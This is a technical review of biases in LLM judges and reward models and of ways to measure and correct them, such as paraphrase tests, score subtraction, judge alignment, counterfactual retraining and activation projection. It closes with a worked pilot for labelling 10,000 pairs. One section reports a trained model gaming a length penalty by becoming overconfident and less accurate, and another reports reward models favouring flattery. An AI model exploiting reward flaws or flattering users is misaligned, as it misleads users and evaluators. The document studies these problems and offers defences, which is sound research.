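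Testing a judge for name bias requires changing the name without changing the facts. This is impossible when the question is which of two rivers is longer, because changing the name changes the river, and popularity may be a reasonable cue there anyway. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used job applicants, whose names can be changed this way. They gave three models applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, which was either that of one of 995 public figures or an invented name matched for region and gender.

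When the profile mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised the leadership rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but made no difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The GPT result was not significant in the data Wang and Song had set aside for confirmation. Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no reliable effect, so the models were probably responding to the person they associated with the full name. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about name frequency.

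Substitution can also remove useful information. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) renamed the characters in 525 multiple-choice questions about dialogue, keeping ranks and relationships the same. It dropped 17 questions that depended on a name or could not be fixed. Four of the five models tested then lost 3.5 to 9.7 points of accuracy on average, perhaps because the original names had helped them recall the story. In a test of judges, a similar loss could look like a bias towards the original names.

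### Does a paraphrase keep the quality the same?

One objection to the paired design is that rewording an answer can make it better or worse. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite mathematics problems and other sentences in more common and less common words. They kept a pair only if three annotators agreed that both versions kept the original meaning. Only 738 of 1,319 mathematics problems and 526 of 1,012 sentences for translation passed.

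Even among the pairs that passed, Llama-3.3-70B solved 88.8% of the problems in common words but only 80.5% of those in rare words. A judge might therefore give a rare wording a low score because it misreads the text, not because it prefers familiar words. Both would be effects of frequency, but they would need different remedies.

An experiment could separate a judge's frequency bias from its response to real quality by testing four versions of each answer: correct in common words, correct in rare words, wrong in common words, and wrong in rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) does something similar for grammar by comparing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at controlled levels of word frequency. It separates a sentence's overall probability from the model's preference for the grammatical sentence.

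Suppose a judge favours the correct answer over the wrong one by 2.0 in log-odds when both use common words. If the margin is still 2.0 when both use rare words, the rare wording has not made the judge worse at telling the two answers apart. Any preference for the common-word version of the same correct answer is then a bias about style. If the margin falls to 1.0, the rare words have made the judge worse at detecting the error.

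Rewriting also introduces unrequested changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they told it to change something else. Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of word frequency, a model would reword an answer in rare words, then reword the result in common words, and the evaluator would compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites would have the typing errors corrected, so the corrections would not affect the comparison.

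In one test, Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with single rewrites made a reward model appear to penalize opening vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gave the correct result, an effect close to zero.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the other effects. The first assumption is doubtful for frequency, because replacing common words with rare ones can produce awkward phrases, while the reverse usually makes a text plainer.

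In *AGC-Bench* (2026), researchers rewrote 50 pieces of creative work while keeping every idea, turning human writing into polished AI style and AI writing into casual human style. The judge's average score rose slightly both times, by 0.40 and 0.52 on a scale from 10 to 50. If the judge had simply preferred the polished style, its score should have fallen when the AI writing was made casual. The rewriting itself may have caused the small gains, so a test in only one direction could have mistaken them for a style preference.

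### What human ratings can settle

Human ratings can show whether readers find two versions equally good. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and people both strongly favoured answers with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half, because the reward models favoured it much more than people did.

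The jargon result fits poorly with the idea that reward models simply prefer common words, because technical terms such as "adipocyte lipolysis" are rare in general text. These terms may still be predictable in a medical answer, and a reward model may have learned to associate them with expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people slightly preferred jargon in the models' training data, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none.

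Small panels can detect only large differences. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a preference is about 10 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared formatted and plain versions of the same content. Four of five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on the same 30 pairs. This shows that some judges favored formatting far more often than these two readers did. The sample is too small to show whether readers in general slightly prefer formatted text, especially as the two readers agreed on only 53% of pairs.

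If users share a judge's preference for familiar wording, whether it counts as bias depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The preference is part of what the judge should measure when developers want to predict which answer users will like. To find out which answer is correct, developers need questions with known answers.

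## Which corrections work in practice?

The choice of correction depends first on what a team can access. Some methods need the model's output probabilities for a verdict, others need its weights, and a few need only extra model calls or human labels.

| Correction | What it needs | What it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual or batch calibration | Verdict probabilities | Priors over verdict words or letters | Few or no extra calls |
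| Order averaging | A second call per pair | Position and letter together | Twice the calls |
| PriDe or CalibraEval | Verdict probabilities | Letters, or letters and positions | Extra arrangements of some or all pairs |
| Surface-quality subtraction | Probabilities from two models, or a second prompt | Fluent or familiar wording | A second score per answer |
| Aligning several judges | Verdicts from many judges | Preferences that differ between judges | Every judge on every training pair |
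| Counterfactual retraining | Model weights and rewritten answers | A chosen feature, such as jargon | Rewriting and training |
| Activation projection | Model weights and contrasting answers | A feature that follows one direction inside the model | Almost nothing once set up |
| Statistical correction | Trusted labels | Any feature the team can measure | Human labelling |

Surface-quality subtraction comes closest to correcting a preference for familiar text, because it can use a language model's probabilities. Researchers have tested counterfactual retraining and activation projection on features such as length and jargon, so using either to correct a preference for common words is an extrapolation.

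### Subtracting surface quality

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried to stop judges from rewarding polished answers that ignore the instruction. Their correction is a subtraction:

corrected score = P − αQ

P is the judge's score for an answer, Q estimates how good the answer looks on the surface, and α sets how much of Q to subtract from P. The method first rescales P and Q to the same range. Suppose a polished answer that misses the point has a P of 0.9 and a Q of 0.8, while a plain correct answer has a P of 0.8 and a Q of 0.4. If α is 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the plain answer ranks higher.

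One version computes P from the log-probability that an instruction-tuned model assigns to the answer, and Q from the log-probability that a pretrained model without that tuning assigns to it. Familiar wording raises both scores, so subtracting removes some of its advantage. With α at 1 and no rescaling, the result would be the log ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward.

The researchers tested this on LLMBar with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Average accuracy on the four adversarial sets, where the worse answer often looks better, rose from 43.6% to 65.9%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed (70.0% to 71.5%). A second version asks the judge for a separate score that covers only surface qualities, so it doesn't need probabilities. With GPT-4, this version raised adversarial accuracy from 59.4% to 66.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.0% to 83.5%.

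The large gains come from pairs designed to make surface quality misleading, so gains on ordinary data should be much smaller. When α rose above 0.8, accuracy fell on both kinds of pair. Zhou and colleagues explain that people also value fluency and detail, so removing all influence of these qualities makes the judge worse.

### Aligning several judges

Another approach uses the disagreements between judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten language models answer the same questions and judge each other's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model. Elo ratings come from chess, and they change after each comparison:

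new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one comparison can move the rating. UDA (unsupervised debiasing alignment) trains a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network's inputs represent the two candidate answers and the judge's own answer to the question, so it can adjust K and the result when one candidate resembles the judge's answer. Its training target is the average of the ten judges' original ratings, so training requires no human labels.

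On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a team that can run all ten would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for correcting a single judge after the network has been trained.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that a correction works. Removing the inputs based on the judge's own answer reduced the spread by slightly more, 66.2%, but lowered the correlation with human ratings to 0.51, which was worse than with no correction.

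The paper's simplified analysis shows why a shared bias can survive. It assumes that alignment moves each judge's error towards the average error:

new error = a × own error + (1 − a) × average error

Here a is between 0 and 1, where 0 means complete alignment. If three judges overrate a model by 60, 0 and −60 points, complete alignment reduces every error to zero. If they overrate it by 80, 50 and 20 points, each error becomes 50 and the total stays at 150.

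Self-preference suits this method because it differs between judges. On one benchmark, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the other judges' ratings. A preference for common words may be more uniform, since most models learn from similar text. Alignment would then preserve the preference and remove the disagreements that might have revealed it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

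### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Developers with access to the weights can train the preference away. An early example is *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which added 8,504 pairs of answers to a judge's training data. In these pairs, the worse answer had the more appealing style. For some of them, GPT-4 wrote a polished answer to a slightly different question, and a weaker model answered the original question. The extra pairs improved the judge in every category of three benchmarks.

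Park and colleagues also describe a "familiar knowledge bias", in which judges prefer an answer containing well-known facts or idioms to one that follows the instruction. This bias resembles a frequency prior, but it concerns familiar content more than common words. Their test set covers six kinds of bias with only 80 cases, and they did not compare the errors with counts from any training text.

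Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted reward models' preference for particular features of style, such as jargon. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples.

The researchers measured how often a reward model disagreed with most people about which of two versions was better. They call this rate "miscalibration", though it differs from both usual meanings of calibration. The rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with no real change in accuracy on RewardBench. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

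The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, so they needed no correction. The new pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, which teaches a model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. A team that wrote only the rejected answers in common words could create a preference for rare words.

A safer design would include two equally good paraphrases twice, with each as the winner once. If their rewards differ by d, the combined loss is

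−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This is smallest when d = 0, so training pushes the two rewards together.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Their method, activation projection, changes h, the list of numbers that a reward model's final layer converts into the reward. To find the direction associated with a feature, the researchers average h over answers with the feature and over similar answers without it, then take the difference:

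p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it) / length of that difference

They then remove some or all of that direction from every new answer:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and setting α = 1 removes all of that component. If w is the reward layer's weight vector, the reward changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). For example, if w · p is 0.4 and two answers have p · h values of 3 and 1, full projection lowers their rewards by 1.2 and 0.4, so the first answer's advantage over the second shrinks by 0.8.

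Five reward models averaged 70.1% accuracy on RewardBench 2 before correction. Their average was the same after projection for expressions of uncertainty, and 69.3% after projection for length, for position or for everything together. The paper's statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, but that margin is lenient because the top five models on the leaderboard were only about 5 points apart.

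In a test closer to real use, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. Among answers to the same problem, projection reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The strength of the projection, α, has to be chosen carefully. The researchers measured how well the reward models' preference for "low", "medium" or "high" confidence matched whether an answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but vanished at 1.5. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 and fell to 0.10 at 1.

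Projection worked poorly for flattery because it could not reduce a reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues argue that sensitivity to a language model's style is similarly hard to remove, because it is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt in several non-linear ways. A single direction can't capture such an effect. Sensitivity to word frequency might be easier to remove, since a team could find its direction by comparing paraphrases that use common words with ones that use rare words, but that direction could also include clarity.

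### When one bias replaces another

Even when a correction removes the bias it targets, the model being trained can learn to exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One possible reason is that the model dropped expressions of doubt along with the padding.

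The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that checked only those would have missed the damage. The researchers also prove, more generally, that a successful correction, a switch to another bias, and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer.

A correction that makes rewards uncorrelated with length on the test answers may not work during training, because training moves the language model towards different answers. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing with at least two language models, either by training them or by using the corrected reward to choose among their answers. They also recommend tracking several features at once, including correctness, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed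 reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

### Typed decision models and the CALM tests

Typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that became available in 2026, return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and write no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared eight of these models with seven LLM judges.

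They used the tests from CALM, Ye and colleagues' benchmark for measuring biases in judges. Each test starts with a pair of answers, one known to be better. The researchers change one thing that should not affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. For example, they rewrite an answer in an angry or cheerful tone, add a fake citation, or state that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. In one test, they instead break the reasoning in the better answer, so the verdict should change.

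Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. The researchers therefore calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by a plain repeat

They counted a judge as biased when the 95% confidence interval for the excess lay entirely above 5 points. The table shows four of the twelve tests.

| Change to the prompt | Typed models biased (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges biased (of 5) |
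|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 8 | 0 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Credit the worse answer to a famous model | 3 | 0 |
| Pad the better answer | 3 | 5 |

An emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed models. When the better answer had this tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which could justify some of this drop.

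Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the typical typed model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models were penalising citations wherever they appeared, but a test that put them only on worse answers would have made this bias look like good judgement. Tests for word frequency bias can have the same problem, so they should put the common wording on the better answer in half the pairs.

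At the median, the typed models cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges. They also return probabilities, which help identify unreliable verdicts. In most tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But changing the tone of the better answer or adding a citation to it could reverse even confident verdicts. Models with well-calibrated probabilities were also not less biased. None of the tests varied how common the words in an answer were.

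### What developers report

Corrections that developers describe for their own models need independent testing. Skywork and AllenAI selected training data to stop their reward models from favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues found that several of the resulting models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

TypeSafe, which makes a typed decision model called Jev, recommends asking a separate question for each criterion, such as accuracy or helpfulness, instead of one question about which answer is better. Lukassen and colleagues tested this on all eight typed models. At the same level of confidence, asking separate questions reduced the odds of a cue changing the verdict by 21%. But it also made the models less confident, so about as many verdicts changed overall (11.3%, versus 10.9% with the single question). It cost about twice as much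 for four of the models and about six times as much for the other four.

### When the provider hides token probabilities

A team that sees only a judge's written verdicts, and not its probabilities, can still swap the order of answers, hide authors, compare paraphrases and collect human labels. It can also ask for a separate surface-quality score, as in the prompt version of the subtraction. Repeating a call is a poor way to estimate the probabilities, because the 2026 LLM judges in the October comparison repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on everyday prompts.

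Soumik compared nine strategies that use only written verdicts. In one of the best, the judge reasons and scores five criteria before choosing, then the call is repeated with the answers swapped. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. It made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Judging each pair in both answer orders with a simpler prompt lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. This is mostly because of how ties were scored. When the two verdicts differed, the method declared a tie, which counted as wrong because every pair had a correct winner. If a judge's verdict changes with the order on 20% of pairs, it is right on about half of those pairs in a single order, so marking them all wrong lowers its accuracy by about 10 points. Counting each tie as half right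 would remove most of the loss.

### A worked case: labelling 10,000 pairs

Suppose a team uses a judge to label 10,000 pairs of answers for training a reward model. Random errors in the labels will do limited harm. If they reverse 10% of the labels, an answer that should win 80% of the time wins 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Its log-odds of winning fall from 1.39 to 1.05, but it still wins most of the time, so with enough pairs the reward model can learn which answer is better.

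Collecting more labels does not correct a shared prior. If the judge adds 0.3 to the log-odds of whichever answer uses more common words, the reward model can learn this bonus, and more labels only help it learn the bonus more accurately. If the team then trains a language model with β = 0.1, the bonus adds 3 to the log-odds and turns a 50–50 choice into 95–5.

Removing authors' names and shuffling the order of the answers are sensible first corrections, and neither needs extra model calls. Shuffling turns position bias into something close to random error, because an answer's position isn't an input to the reward model. It doesn't do the same for bias toward familiar wording, because the wording moves with the answer.

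The next checks use a pilot of 500 pairs. The judge has to label these anyway, so the table counts only the extra calls.

| Check | Extra judge calls | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide authors and shuffle the order | 0 | Cleaning the text |
| Repeat the pilot unchanged | 500 | None |
| Swap the answers | 500 | None |
| Swap the letters, in both orders | 1,000 | None |
| Compare 250 pairs of paraphrases, in both orders | 500 | About 900 rewriting calls and a human check |
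| Collect human verdicts on 300 pilot pairs | 0 | Human labelling |
| Judge the other 9,500 pairs in the second order | 9,500 | None |

The first six checks take 2,500 judge calls. They would cost less than $4 at about $1.50 per 1,000 judgements, the median price for the 2026 LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' comparison. Using the judge to label all 10,000 pairs would cost about $15 in one order and $30 in both. Long answers would cost more to judge, but human labelling would probably still be the main expense.

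Comparing the repeat with the swap shows whether judging pairs in the second order is worthwhile. If a repeat changes 3% of the verdicts and a swap changes 4%, the other 9,500 calls will achieve little. If a swap changes 20%, the team should judge every pair in both orders and either average the probabilities or leave out pairs with conflicting verdicts. If the team uses both orders, it can skip the test of letters.

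The team can produce the paraphrases with the double rewriting described earlier, which gives one version in rare words and one in common words. It should start with about 450 answers to get 250 usable pairs, because only a little over half of Lu and colleagues' rewrites passed their check on meaning. With 250 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If the judge chooses the common wording 60% of the time and people choose it 50% of the time, the judge's extra preference is about 0.4 in log-odds.

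The team could then subtract a matching amount from the judge's log-odds on other pairs, scaled in proportion to how much the wording differs. If the team has only the judge's written verdicts, it could add the paraphrases to the reward model's training data, with each version labeled the winner once.

A team can use human verdicts to decide whether to keep the subtraction. If it changes the winner in 30 of the 300 labelled pairs, the new winner would have to match the human verdict in at least 21 of those 30 for the improvement to be statistically significant. With fewer matches, the team should leave the subtraction off. The team should also leave it off if people share the judge's preference and the aim is to predict what people will like.

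A correction that passes the pilot with one judge may harm another, because judges' biases can differ, as they did between the cheap and frontier judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* The team should repeat the pilot if it changes its judge.

The last check, done after training, compares a reward model trained on the corrected labels with one trained on the original labels. The team can generate 64 answers to each of 200 prompts with each of two language models (25,600 answers in total), then use each reward model to select the best answer to every prompt. If the corrected reward model selects answers with fewer common words but more jargon, or shorter answers with more mistakes, the correction has replaced one bias with another.
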